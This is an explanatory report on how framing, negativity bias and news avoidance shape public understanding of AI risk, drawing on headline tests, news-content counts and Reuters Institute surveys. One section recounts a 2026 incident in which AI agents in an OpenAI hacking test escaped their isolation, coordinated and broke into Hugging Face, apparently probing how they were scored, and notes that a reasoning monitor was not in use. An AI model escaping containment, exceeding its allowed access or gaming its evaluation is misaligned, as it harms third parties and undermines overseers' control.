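# Media negativity, news avoidance and public understanding of AI risk

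## What do framing, news avoidance and constructive journalism mean?

News about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) covers harms that vary widely in size and certainty. Some are already happening, such as scams with cloned voices, hiring software that treats one group of applicants worse than another, break-ins at companies' computer systems, and chatbots that give children dangerous advice. Job loss is visible in some occupations and only a forecast in others. The news also covers loss of control, the prospect that advanced AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them and nobody can correct or stop them. The most extreme harm is human extinction, which was the subject of public warnings in September 2026.

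Journalists who write about AI risk have to decide what to put first, and researchers in psychology, political science and journalism studies have studied for decades how such decisions affect audiences. Framing is the choice of angle. News avoidance is deliberately turning away from the news. Constructive journalism is a movement to report responses to problems as well as the problems themselves. Much of the research starts from negativity bias, the tendency to notice and react to bad news more strongly than to good news. This bias gives editors a reason to lead with danger, but it may also wear readers out.

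### Frames and agendas

A frame is the angle a story takes on an event through the facts, causes and remedies it stresses. In the most widely used account, *Framing*, the political scientist Robert Entman (1993) described framing as selecting parts of reality and making them more salient, by which he meant easier to notice, make sense of and remember. A frame can include a definition of a problem, a diagnosis of its causes, a moral judgment and a suggested remedy, though many frames leave out at least one of these. His example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgment, and US support for the other side as the remedy.

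What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman noted that in the debate before the Gulf War, US news offered two remedies: war soon, or sanctions with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was not part of the frame, so it could win few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to discuss it. Two of his cautions also apply to AI coverage. A frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on readers, because they bring their own ideas to it. Researchers who only count positive and negative words will miss the frame, because some statements in a story matter far more than others.

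Entman's clearest evidence came from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that threatened to kill 600. Program A would save 200 people for certain. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose A. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same programs in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people would die for certain. Under B, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose A. Each program saves 200 people on average under either description, so the wording alone accounts for the reversal.

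Framing concerns how journalists present an issue, while agenda-setting concerns how much coverage they give it. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) reported a small study of the 1968 US presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying, and sorted the political coverage of nine news outlets by issue and prominence. The amount of prominent coverage each main issue received matched the voters' concerns almost perfectly, with a correlation of .967, where 1 is a perfect match. Even among voters who leaned towards one candidate, concerns were closer to the news as a whole than to news about their own side in 18 of 24 comparisons.

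McCombs and Shaw borrowed their summary from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but succeeds remarkably well in telling them "what to think about". They added that a correlation does not prove this effect. They had compared one group of voters with one body of news, and a war can fill the front page and worry voters without either causing the other. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how later work moved closer to framing by also studying the prominence of an issue's attributes.

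### Five outcomes that people run together

"Does alarming coverage work?" has no single answer, because coverage can change at least five things.

*Attention* is whether people click on a story, read it or remember it. *Belief* is what people think is true or likely, including their factual knowledge and the chance they give to an AI catastrophe. *Salience*, as pollsters use the word, is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about. Entman applied it more narrowly, to details within a text. *Trust* is confidence in the outlet, in the scientists and companies that journalists quote, or in the governments that would have to act. *Policy support* is whether people favor a particular measure, such as compulsory safety tests before a model's release.

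Someone can put the chance of an AI disaster at one in ten, rank it well below rent and health care, distrust everyone who talks about it on television, and still support compulsory testing of AI. A story that doubled that person's estimate might not change their priorities, their trust or their support for testing. McCombs and Shaw cited Joseph Trenaman and Denis McQuail's finding that voters in Britain's 1959 general election learned from television but hardly changed their attitudes.

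Support for a policy also depends on what the question stresses. Entman quoted research on attitudes to AIDS in which a majority backed the rights of patients when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority backed mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Two polls on AI regulation can differ just as sharply even if nobody has changed their mind.

### One break-in, three frames

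In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted about 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages and some 700 that joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The other details below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The three openings are the author's own, and no outlet published them.

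A *catastrophic frame* presents AI chiefly as a possible cause of human extinction or of disaster on a comparable scale:

> In July, hundreds of AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and worked together to attack another company's software-sharing platform, though no human had told them to. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" and writes that its models are reaching abilities that could allow real loss of control. If far stronger systems escape in the same way and nobody can switch them off, humanity may not be able to recover.

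A *present-harm frame* stresses harms that have already happened or are close, such as job loss, scams, bias and harm to children. For the same event:

> Over a July weekend, AI agents from a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. They got into internal datasets and took several of Hugging Face's login credentials. Hugging Face has rebuilt the affected machines and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It advises users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. It is unclear who will be held responsible for the damage.

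A *solution frame* reports a response to a problem, with evidence of how well it works and where it falls short:

> Closer monitoring might have stopped the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI already had software that scans its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on the test where the attack began. From the records, the company estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI now requires such monitoring in tests of its most capable models, a lesson for any laboratory that monitors its products more closely than its experiments. However, the estimate is OpenAI's own, and its engineers made it knowing how the attack had happened. Some OpenAI staff had also noticed odd behavior in May, but nobody followed it up in time.

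Every sentence in the three openings matches the record, except the forecast that ends the catastrophic one. The openings differ in how they do Entman's four jobs. The catastrophic opening presents future AI as the problem and offers no remedy. The present-harm opening presents the problem as a break-in, with a victim, a responsible company and some practical advice. The solution opening presents it as a gap in monitoring that other laboratories could close. The openings also omit different facts. The catastrophic opening leaves out that Hugging Face caught the intruders and removed them, and that, in METR's judgment, the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. The solution opening barely mentions what Hugging Face lost.

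A solution frame needs evidence about whether a remedy works, not just a mention of the remedy. The catastrophic opening would still have been catastrophic if it had ended with a call for a worldwide pause in AI development, because readers would have had no evidence about whether a pause works.

Published coverage used similar frames. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* treated the event as a breach, covering a report to law enforcement and open questions about liability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) focused on OpenAI's response, including a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned training run. One of the outside investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

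### News avoidance and constructive journalism

*Selective news avoidance* means deliberately turning away from the news sometimes or often while still following some of it. *Consistent news avoidance* means following almost no news at all. Polls usually ask about the selective kind, and what people say they try to do may differ from what they watch and read. *The North Star* (Lee, 2026), a study of Nordic newsrooms, reports that the share of people in Denmark who say they sometimes or often try to avoid the news rose from 14 percent in 2017 to 27 percent in 2025.

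Danish journalists had begun to debate remedies well before that. In December 2008 Ulrik Haagerup, then news director of the public broadcaster DR, published an essay in the newspaper *Politiken* that asked colleagues to look for solutions and inspiration as well as death and misery. *Konstruktiv journalistik*, a Danish-Norwegian white paper from the University of Southern Denmark (SDU), treats that essay as the start of the modern debate. Cathrine Gyldensted brought in positive psychology, the study of what makes people flourish, with *Innovating News Journalism through Positive Psychology* (2011), her thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, for which 710 people read a conventional negative story and one of five rewritten versions. *Constructive Journalism*, which she later wrote with Karen McIntyre, defined the approach as applying techniques from positive psychology to news work while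 keeping journalism's core functions. Haagerup's Constructive Institute opened in Aarhus in 2017.

The ambition is much older. Bro (2019), in *Constructive journalism*, traced it to the "action journalism" of the years around 1900 and the "public journalism" of the late twentieth century. According to the white paper, an obituary also praised the newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer as "constructive".

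Constructive journalism means reporting that adds responses, context and prospects to coverage of a problem. The Constructive Institute's white paper *Why Constructive Journalism?* lists three pillars: focusing on solutions, covering nuance and promoting democratic conversation. It describes the aim as reflection, understanding and the capacity to act. The capacity to act is close to what psychologists call *efficacy*, the belief that a response would work and that one can carry it out, alone or with others.

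*Solutions journalism* is the stricter form. It concentrates on the first of the institute's pillars and investigates one response and its results. Its main promoter is the Solutions Journalism Network, an American nonprofit. The journalist Tina Rosenberg co-founded it in 2013, as Mathematica's *Tina Rosenberg on the Role of Evidence in Solutions Journalism* (2023) recounts, and her fellow founder David Bornstein became its chief executive, according to DRK Foundation's *Solutions Journalism Network*. The criteria in Solutions Journalism Network's *How do I know it's Solutions Journalism?* are four:

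1. Response: the story centers on an attempt to deal with a social problem and explains how it worked or why it failed.
2. Insight: readers elsewhere can draw a lesson from it.
3. Evidence: the reporter gives data or qualitative results. A new idea with little evidence can still qualify, provided the reporter admits the lack and explains why the idea deserves coverage anyway.
4. Limitations: the reporter covers what does not work, or works only in some places.

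The solution opening on Hugging Face follows this list. Without its last two sentences it would read like a company announcement.

Advocates insist that constructive journalism is not cheerful news. In Lee's account of the institute's rule, a constructive story must begin with a societal problem, and the journalist must question the solution as hard as the problem. Haagerup (2015), in *Constructive News*, opposed replacing watchdog reporting and rejected the sweet item before the weather forecast. The distinction has been less clear in practice. His 2008 essay also asked for stories about joy and quality of life, and his book praised *The Huffington Post*, whose effort began as a section called "HuffPost Good News". In Norway, the public broadcaster NRK gathered hopeful stories under the title "Bright Spot" during the COVID-19 pandemic. Gyldensted's five versions of a story changed its language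 and emotional tone rather than adding evidence about a response. An experiment on "constructive" news may therefore have tested a more pleasant mood, coverage of a tested remedy, or a mixture, and anyone who applies its result to AI needs to know which.

Some journalists object that nuance, context and varied sources are simply good journalism. According to the white paper, however, published work often falls short of that ideal, and a consistent search for solutions is new to modern newsrooms.

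### How researchers measure effects

A *survey experiment* shows randomly chosen groups different messages and compares their answers. Because chance decides who reads what, a difference between large groups most likely comes from the messages. The method has two weaknesses. Participants read a text that many of them would have skipped at home, and they usually answer minutes later, so a short-lived reaction can look like a change of mind. The conclusions also depend on how the messages differ. Kahneman and Tversky's two wordings described identical outcomes, but the three Hugging Face openings differ in facts and tone as well as angle. An experiment with them could show which one frightened people most, but not which of those differences was responsible.

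In a *field test of headlines*, a news site shows different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen visitors and counts the clicks. Because these are real readers who do not know they are in a test, the results are good evidence about attention. Clicks do not measure belief, trust or policy support.

In a *repeated poll*, researchers ask a new sample of people the same question each time. This method is well suited to measuring salience and can detect a change after a large event, but it cannot separate the event's effect from that of other news that month. Results also vary by chance. With random samples of 1,000 people, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, and the change between two such polls has a margin of more than 4 points.

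A change can be stated in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting level. Danish news avoidance rose from 14 to 27 percent, an increase of 13 percentage points, or 93 percent of the starting level. The same percentage-point change is a larger relative change when the starting level is lower. If 10 of every 1,000 visitors click on a calm headline and 12 click on a frightening one, the frightening headline draws 20 percent more clicks, but the difference is 0.2 percentage points.

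## How alarming is coverage of AI, and does alarm draw readers?

Most news about the dangers of AI concerns jobs, elections, privacy and discrimination. Extinction made up a small part of that coverage through 2024, when the published counts end. In a very large archive of headline tests, each negative word added only about three clicks per 10,000 views, and words that express fear reduced clicks.

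### What the coverage contains

There is still little large-scale research on AI news. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, describes the literature on public talk about AI as relatively small, though with some ambitious work. One study of 30 years of *The New York Times* found both a growing concern about losing control of AI and hope for benefits in areas such as health care.

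*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the most useful count for comparing extinction with other harms. The researchers searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept national news outlets and dropped corporate and technical blogs. They lost most of the remaining articles to paywalls and dead links, which left 42,853 from 168 outlets in 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarized each negative effect in a sentence, which gave 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand, with almost perfect agreement, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

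The shares below are shares of those 16,312 articles. They add up to more than 100 percent because one article can report several harms.

| Kind of harm | What it includes | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, election misinformation, financial instability | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health, loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
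| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes, help with weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control, AI that acts against human interests | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, emissions, mining | 1.9% |

About seven articles mentioned a societal harm for every one that mentioned an existential harm. Economic harms alone appeared in a quarter of the articles. Existential harms appeared in roughly 1,180 articles, or under 3 percent of all 42,853 that the researchers collected, fewer than two in five of which reported any harm.

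The 7.2 percent only approximates the share of news with a catastrophic frame, and it could be too high or too low. An article about hiring software that quotes one expert on extinction in its last paragraph counts as existential, although extinction is not its angle. Help with biological weapons, which could kill on an enormous scale, is counted under content safety. The societal row includes forecasts of mass unemployment as well as layoffs that have happened, so it is not purely present harm either. GPT-4o also put about 15 percent of the hand-sorted summaries into a plainly wrong category, and the researchers reported only the six categories in which it had found at least 70 percent of the relevant cases. These problems are far too small to close a gap of seven to one.

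A bigger worry is that a simple count of articles ignores prominence, which McCombs and Shaw took into account. A front-page warning from a famous scientist counts the same as a paragraph on page 30. The sample also leaves out paywalled papers, Latin America and everything not in English. Extinction stories may therefore have reached more people than their number implies, but these data can't show whether they did.

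Societal harms ranked first and legal harms second in all six world regions. Existential harms appeared in 9.0 percent of European articles and 6.7 percent of North American ones, and were rarest in Africa. Content safety reached 15.6 percent in the Middle East, about twice the worldwide figure. Legal and rights-related harms were most common in outlets from Australia and its region, at 38.3 percent.

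*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a companion study by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, applied the same method to 12,385 articles from six countries, using seven categories from an MIT repository of AI risks. Socioeconomic and environmental harms, which this study treats as one category, appeared in 44.6 percent of South African articles, 37.3 percent of American ones, 28.9 percent of Indian ones and 25.1 percent of Israeli ones. Malicious use of AI, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, appeared in 31.1 percent of articles in the United States, the lowest share, and 38.6 percent in Australia, the highest. Israeli and South African outlets wrote the most about discrimination and toxic content. The researchers suggest that the history of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain this, which is plausible but speculative.

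Coverage varied with an outlet's politics at least as much as with its location. Among the American articles, malicious use appeared in 43.1 percent of those from right-wing outlets and 36.2 percent of those from left-wing outlets, but the two groups described different threats. Right-wing outlets wrote about a government that would use AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-wing outlets wrote about AI that would spread extremism and baseless claims of voter fraud. On the safety of AI systems themselves, left-wing outlets stressed that chatbots are unreliable and their guardrails crude, while right-wing outlets raised extinction and loss of control. In the worldwide sample, existential harms also appeared more often in articles from right-wing outlets (9.1 percent) than in those from left-wing ones (6.8 percent). The right-wing group in the American sample is small, about 460 articles,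 so its exact percentages deserve little weight.

*An industry-led debate*, a report by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, found that in 2018 right-leaning British outlets already concentrated on automation, investment and national security, while left-leaning ones concentrated on discrimination, bias and privacy. Roe and Perkins later analyzed British headlines about ChatGPT and AI and found no strong polarization.

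These counts show which harms journalists mention, but not the tone of the stories. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the best recent evidence on tone, though only for health care. The study collected 21,773 items about language models in health care, published from December 2022 to December 2024 in news articles, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. The tone was generally positive and grew more so over the two years. Most items described isolated cases. The risks they mentioned were mostly about wrong information, and they rarely explained that a language model composes its answers instead of looking them up, which is why it can be wrong so fluently. News articles and press releases were more likely than TikTok and Reddit to set a case in a wider context.

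One would expect stories about AI in health to be hopeful, so this result is weak evidence about coverage of job loss or loss of control. It is still evidence against the idea that news about AI is uniformly alarming. The more obvious fault in the health coverage was that it explained risks too little.

The largest gap concerns solution frames. Neither Allaham and his colleagues nor Zhou and her colleagues counted how often a story reported a response together with evidence of its results. Allaham's team extracted only harms, so an investigation of a safeguard that worked would be recorded as a story about whatever the safeguard prevented. Zhou's team recorded uses, risks, and whether an item described an isolated case or a wider system. All the data predate the Hugging Face break-in and the extinction warnings of September 2026.

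### What a negative word is worth

Upworthy was an American website that began in 2012, relied on stories that spread through social media, and marketed itself as a positive outlet. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site then tested the most promising ones on its visitors. Researchers later obtained the company's records and published them as the Upworthy Research Archive.

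*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used this archive, an almost ideal field test of headlines, to ask whether negative words attract readers. The researchers worked out their hypotheses and methods on a small part of the archive. They received the main part, with 22,743 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, only after a journal had provisionally accepted their plan. About 105,000 versions of stories had drawn some 5.7 million clicks in more than 370 million views. After the team removed tests in which the headline did not vary, 12,448 tests remained, with 53,699 headlines and 205 million views.

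Words were classified as positive or negative using a standard dictionary. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", and the most common positive ones were "love", "pretty" and "beautiful". In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent.

Both figures are relative changes to a low click rate. The average headline got 139 clicks per 10,000 views. One negative word raises that to about 142, and one positive word lowers it by between one and two clicks. For the median headline, which got 107 clicks per 10,000 views, a negative word adds about two and a half.

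The conclusion is unusually solid because readers were randomly assigned different headlines for the same story, so the wording made the difference. The result also held up with other sentiment dictionaries and statistical models. But the effect is small compared with everything else that separates a good headline from a bad one. For example, Upworthy tested four headlines for a story about a little girl's answers to questions about some cartoons. All four contained a negative word, but the best, which ended "It Still Crushed Me", drew 110 clicks per 10,000 views, while the worst drew 66.

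The result for fear is more relevant to catastrophic headlines about AI. Robertson and colleagues used a second dictionary to count words associated with four emotions, and had predicted that fear, anger and sadness would raise the click rate and joy would lower it. They were right about sadness and joy. A headline one standard deviation higher in sad words, roughly the typical gap between a headline and the average, had 0.7 percent better odds of a click, while the same increase in joyful words lowered the odds by 0.9 percent. Anger had no detectable effect, but the data were not sufficient to establish whether its true effect was zero. Contrary to their prediction, a one standard deviation increase in fear words lowered the odds by 0.7 percent, or about one click per 10,000 views. The same increase in negative words in general added about two clicks per 10,000 views.

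So the most careful evidence on negative headlines does not support the belief that frightening ones attract more readers. But this evidence is limited. The measured loss of readers was tiny. Upworthy's stories covered subjects such as parenting, entertainment, women's rights, government and the economy, and technology was not among the topic groups the researchers identified. A dictionary of fear words also cannot detect how a headline frames its subject. A sober headline reporting a one-in-ten chance of human extinction might contain hardly any fear words and still frighten people badly. Finally, every test compared headlines for a single story, so the results cannot show whether a story about extinction would attract more readers than one about biased hiring software, a comparison closer to the choice an editor faces.

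Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the archive, later reported that about 22 percent of its tests, run between late June 2013 and early January 2014, had probably not assigned visitors to headlines at random. The likely cause was a cache that seems to have shown every visitor the same stored version of a page until that copy expired, then switched to another. Robertson and colleagues reran their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results.

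*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) used the same Upworthy archive to compare the features of winning and losing headlines in 24,333 matched pairs, each written for the same story. Negative words again helped headlines win. Positive words made no statistically clear difference, so it is less certain that they hurt a headline than that negative words help one. Words such as "I" and "my" helped slightly more than negative words did. A model using all the features picked the winning headline 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The two teams' agreement shows that the analysis is sound, but because both used Upworthy's data, it doesn't show that readers of a financial newspaper, or of anything published since 2015, would behave the same way.

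### Sharing is a different act

Robertson and colleagues suspect that fear and anger matter more when people share a story than when they click on one. Unlike clicking, which is private, sharing tells other people something about the person who shares.

The numbers for sharing are larger. In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) counted the Facebook and Twitter posts linking to 95,282 articles published by the *Daily Mail*, *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and the *New York Post* from 2019 to 2021. Negative articles got 1.91 times as many posts as comparable others, with 98 percent more on Facebook and 34 percent more on Twitter.

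The 91 percent increase is not directly comparable with Upworthy's 2.3 percent, because Watson and colleagues compared different articles about different events. The effect survived when they adjusted for topic and other features of the articles, but a massacre differs from a village fair in many ways that no adjustment captures. Their result is best read as evidence that people share bad news more than good news. It doesn't show whether people are also more likely to share the gloomier of two accounts of the same news.

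Even the first half of that has exceptions. In sports, negative articles did better in some of the researchers' samples and worse in others. Their review of earlier work includes a Dutch study in which positive articles did better on Facebook and Twitter, an analysis of *The New York Times* in which positive articles were more likely to make the list of most emailed stories, and a study of some 4,400 Facebook posts in which tone made no difference. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title for six countries. It covers what news organizations post on their own accounts, while Watson and colleagues counted links that anybody posted. Both can be right, since readers may share grim articles more often but give more likes to the cheerful ones that outlets post.

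Watson found that negative articles were shared even more when they were mainly about the political opponents of the outlet's own side. This may matter for AI because much American alarm about it already takes this form, with each side's outlets warning about what the other side will do with the technology. If AI stories follow the same pattern as the political articles in Watson's sample, partisan warnings will be shared most, and warnings about extinction, which name no party, won't get the extra sharing. This is an inference, since Upworthy's tests ended in 2015 and Watson's articles in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and neither team reported separate figures for stories about AI.

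### People differ more than the average suggests

The data on clicks and shares come mostly from English-speaking readers of a handful of sites. To study negativity bias more broadly, Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, ran the same laboratory experiment in 17 countries on six continents, measuring physical reactions to news. The 1,156 participants included people recruited in marketplaces in Ghana, and the laboratory in India was a shed in a construction compound, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why does so much news seem negative?* (2019). Earlier studies had relied heavily on white American students.

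Each participant wore finger sensors and watched seven BBC World News reports in random order, some negative and some more positive. The sensors tracked heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with tiny amounts of sweat and indicates arousal. On average, people had higher skin conductance and more variable heart rates during the negative reports, which the researchers took as a sign that bad news arouses people more and holds their attention better.

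Individuals differed widely from the average when the team estimated how each person's response changed as the reports became more negative. A modest majority reacted more strongly, but about two in five participants showed no bias towards negative news, or a bias towards positive news. MinnPost's *Worldwide, humans are more responsive to negative news, study suggests* (2019) quotes the researchers acknowledging that the samples from some countries would not have shown a statistically significant bias by themselves. Everyone watched British television reports, with captions where necessary, and a Chilean or Senegalese viewer might react differently to a familiar newsreader. Soroka and his colleagues concluded that editors should not underestimate the audience for positive news.

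*Individual-level differences in negativity biases in news selection* reports that, in surveys in the United States, Canada and Sweden, some respondents preferred negative stories much more strongly than others did. Part of this difference persisted when researchers surveyed the same people again, so it seems to reflect personality as well as current news or mood.

Participants in the experiment did not choose the reports and could not switch to something else without leaving the study, so a racing pulse could equally reflect fascination or a wish to be somewhere else. The experiment is good evidence that most people react to bad news, but weak evidence that they want more of it.

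### Why editors follow a number that small

Upworthy's archive of headline tests holds total views and total clicks for each version and nothing about individual visitors, so it cannot show whether a visitor read past the first paragraph, remembered anything the next day or came back. The article is the same whichever headline a person clicks, so a gloomier headline can bring in more readers but does not give them any more to learn. Robertson and colleagues made no claim about what readers felt or believed. Of the five outcomes that coverage can change, clicks are evidence only about attention, and only about its first second or so.

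Editors still have reasons to care about three clicks in 10,000, the simplest being that small gains add up. The headlines that Robertson and colleagues analyzed drew about 2.8 million clicks. If one more negative word in each had raised the total by 2.3 percent, Upworthy would have gained some 64,000 clicks without reporting anything new.

Choosing headlines by audience response also adds up small advantages for negative ones, even when nobody in the newsroom prefers bad news. If two headlines for the same story differ, among the features Gligorić and colleagues measured, only in that one has a negative word, their estimates imply that the negative headline wins about 545 times in 1,000. A news desk that tests 1,000 such pairs and always publishes the winner will therefore publish about 90 more negative headlines than neutral ones, a tilt that can't be seen in any single choice.

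Social media also give journalists a reason to write negative articles. Watson and colleagues point out that journalists can see their negative articles spread further, and that even those who never use social media may notice the extra visitors that links bring to their sites. If journalists respond by writing more such articles, people who read only news sites will also see more bad news. Watson and colleagues measured the incentive but did not test whether journalists respond to it.

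*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a paper about the incentives behind gloomy accounts of human nature, reports that research has long found that newsrooms put negative, large and unexpected events first, and that broadcasters open with crime and violence because such stories hold viewers. Ranking systems on social platforms now often intensify this older preference.

Human extinction did not dominate the news about AI through 2024, although it would be as negative, large and unexpected as an event can be, qualities that should attract coverage. A likely reason is that reporters need events to write about. A wrongful arrest after a faulty face match, or a chatbot that encouraged a man to kill the Queen, provides a date, a victim and a court file. Extinction is a forecast, which a newsroom can report again only when somebody prominent repeats it or something happens that seems to support it. If so,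 the commercial incentive mostly affects how editors present the stories they already have, and coverage of catastrophic risk would come in bursts around warnings and incidents. The counts through 2024 are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

The gains also may not last. Upworthy's click rates fell steeply over the life of the site. Measured in standard deviations, the decline was about 20 times as strong as the effect of negative words. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the site's style worked best while it was new to readers, but Upworthy and its visitors may have changed in other ways over the same two years.

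A headline test could not have alerted the editors to the problem in either case, because it compares only people who are already looking at the page. Someone who found the site's tone wearing and stopped visiting in March is in neither group in April, so the test counts the gloomy headline's three extra clicks but not the lost visitor.

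## Why do people avoid the news, and what do they know about AI?

Headline tests miss people who stop visiting a site because they are tired of gloomy news, but surveys may include them. One such survey is the *Digital News Report*, which Oxford University's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism publishes every year. For the edition published on June 16, 2026, the polling company YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories (Reuters Institute, 2026). Forty-two percent said they sometimes or often avoid the news, compared with 29 percent in 2017, when the institute first asked. The report came out before the Hugging Face break-in and the extinction warnings of September, so it describes the audience before those stories and cannot show how people reacted to them.

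### Who avoids the news

Most of the rise had happened by 2022, when the share was 38 percent. It fell to 36 percent in 2023, according to a Reuters Institute panel on that year's findings, and was 40 percent in both 2024 and 2025. The 2026 report's lead author, Jim Egan, said in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that the latest worldwide figure was basically unchanged. He named Denmark and Norway as exceptions where the share rose significantly, and thought the news at the time might explain the increases.

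Interest in the news has kept falling even while avoidance has levelled off. By Egan's account, the share of people who say they are interested dropped by about 15 percentage points in five years, from close to two thirds to less than half. The institute also groups people by how interested they are in the news and how often they follow it. Casual users, who score low on both, have grown from 16 percent of the audience to about a quarter. "News lovers", the keenest group, have shrunk to between 20 and 25 percent. Those who remain are as loyal and enthusiastic as before, so an outlet that studies only its regular readers may not notice the decline.

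News avoidance varies widely between countries. In 2025, 63 percent of people in Bulgaria said they sometimes or often avoid the news, as did 61 percent in Turkey and Croatia and 60 percent in Greece. The share was 21 percent in Taiwan and 11 percent in Japan. The gap between Bulgaria and Japan is four times as large as the worldwide rise in avoidance since 2017. National factors, such as a country's politics, its press or how people there understand the survey question, must matter far more than any story that all countries share, such as warnings about AI.

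Young people avoid the news only slightly more than older people do. In 2025, 42 percent of people aged 18 to 24 sometimes or often avoided the news, compared with 37 percent of those aged 55 and over, according to the Reuters Institute's *Understanding young news audiences at a time of rapid change*. Both figures had risen by 12 percentage points since 2017. The institute uses only countries it surveyed every year for comparisons over time, so adding new countries did not cause the rise.

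In the 2024 survey, 43 percent of women and 34 percent of men said the amount of news wore them out, Press Gazette reported. The overall figure was 39 percent, up from 28 percent in 2019. It rose by 18 points in Spain but by only 3 in the United States, where more people were already tired of the news in 2019.

### The reasons people give

For the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* (2025), YouGov asked people who avoid the news often, sometimes or occasionally why they do so, and let them choose several reasons. This group included 68,542 people, about 71 percent of the sample. The last column below converts the institute's figures into approximate shares of everyone in the survey.

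| Reason for avoiding the news (2025) | Share of avoiders | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| It has a negative effect on my mood | 39% | 28% |
| The amount of news wears me out | 31% | 22% |
| There is too much coverage of war and conflict | 30% | 21% |
| There is too much coverage of politics | 29% | 20% |
| There is nothing I can do with the information | 20% | 14% |
| It leads to arguments I would rather avoid | 18% | 13% |
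| It doesn't feel relevant to my life | 18% | 13% |
| It is too hard to understand | 9% | 6% |

The fifth reason is closest to a lack of efficacy. Younger people were more likely to say they feel powerless about problems such as climate change and economic insecurity. In one of the institute's earlier interview studies, a 22-year-old British woman said that political news "makes me feel small" and that her views would change nothing. A catastrophic story about AI with no remedy could easily leave a reader feeling the same way. But twice as many avoiders complained about the news's effect on their mood as about having nothing they could do. Adding a remedy to a story would address the less common complaint, and would address the more common one only if the story was also less upsetting to read.

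Among people who avoid the news, 15 percent of those aged 18 to 24 said it is hard to understand, compared with 5 percent of those aged 55 and over. One young man told the institute's researchers that anybody who had missed the start of the Brexit story would have to look up everything from scratch. AI news is hard to follow for the same reason. A report that agents have escaped from a test means little to someone who does not know what an agent is or why a company would test one.

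The list is only a rough guide to why people avoid the news. Respondents choose from set answers, and "it harms my mood" sounds better than "I would rather watch football". War and politics each had their own answer, but AI was not among the leading reasons. Someone who avoided the news because they were tired of AI stories would most likely have chosen mood or overload, and the results would not show which stories were the cause.

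### Needing a break and tuning out

The institute separates two groups of avoiders. Consistent avoiders typically have little interest in the news and less education. Selective avoiders feel overloaded and protect themselves by avoiding the news at certain times or on certain topics. Benjamin Toff, Ruth Palmer and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied the consistent group in their book *Avoiding the News* (2023), partly through interviews in Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They argue that avoidance depends on who people are and how the news fits into their daily lives, as well as on what the news contains.

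For consistent news avoiders, the tone of an article about AI may matter very little, because they will probably never open it. Softening a headline about extinction is therefore unlikely to win them back. They are more likely to hear about AI from a colleague, a video or a chatbot.

Selective avoiders do see the headlines. In *Too much news*, an essay about their book of the same name, University of Bergen media scholars Moe and Ytre-Arne (2026) say these people have reached saturation, a tipping point at which the news no longer seems valuable and they need a break, at least for a while. Moe and Ytre-Arne regard saturation as part of how people relate to the news and reject the idea that avoiders have stopped caring. The people they studied were tired of wars and celebrities, but found the mixture hardest to take. One of the essay's examples is a warning that AI threatens humanity's existence,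 followed by a report on an influencer's new haircut.

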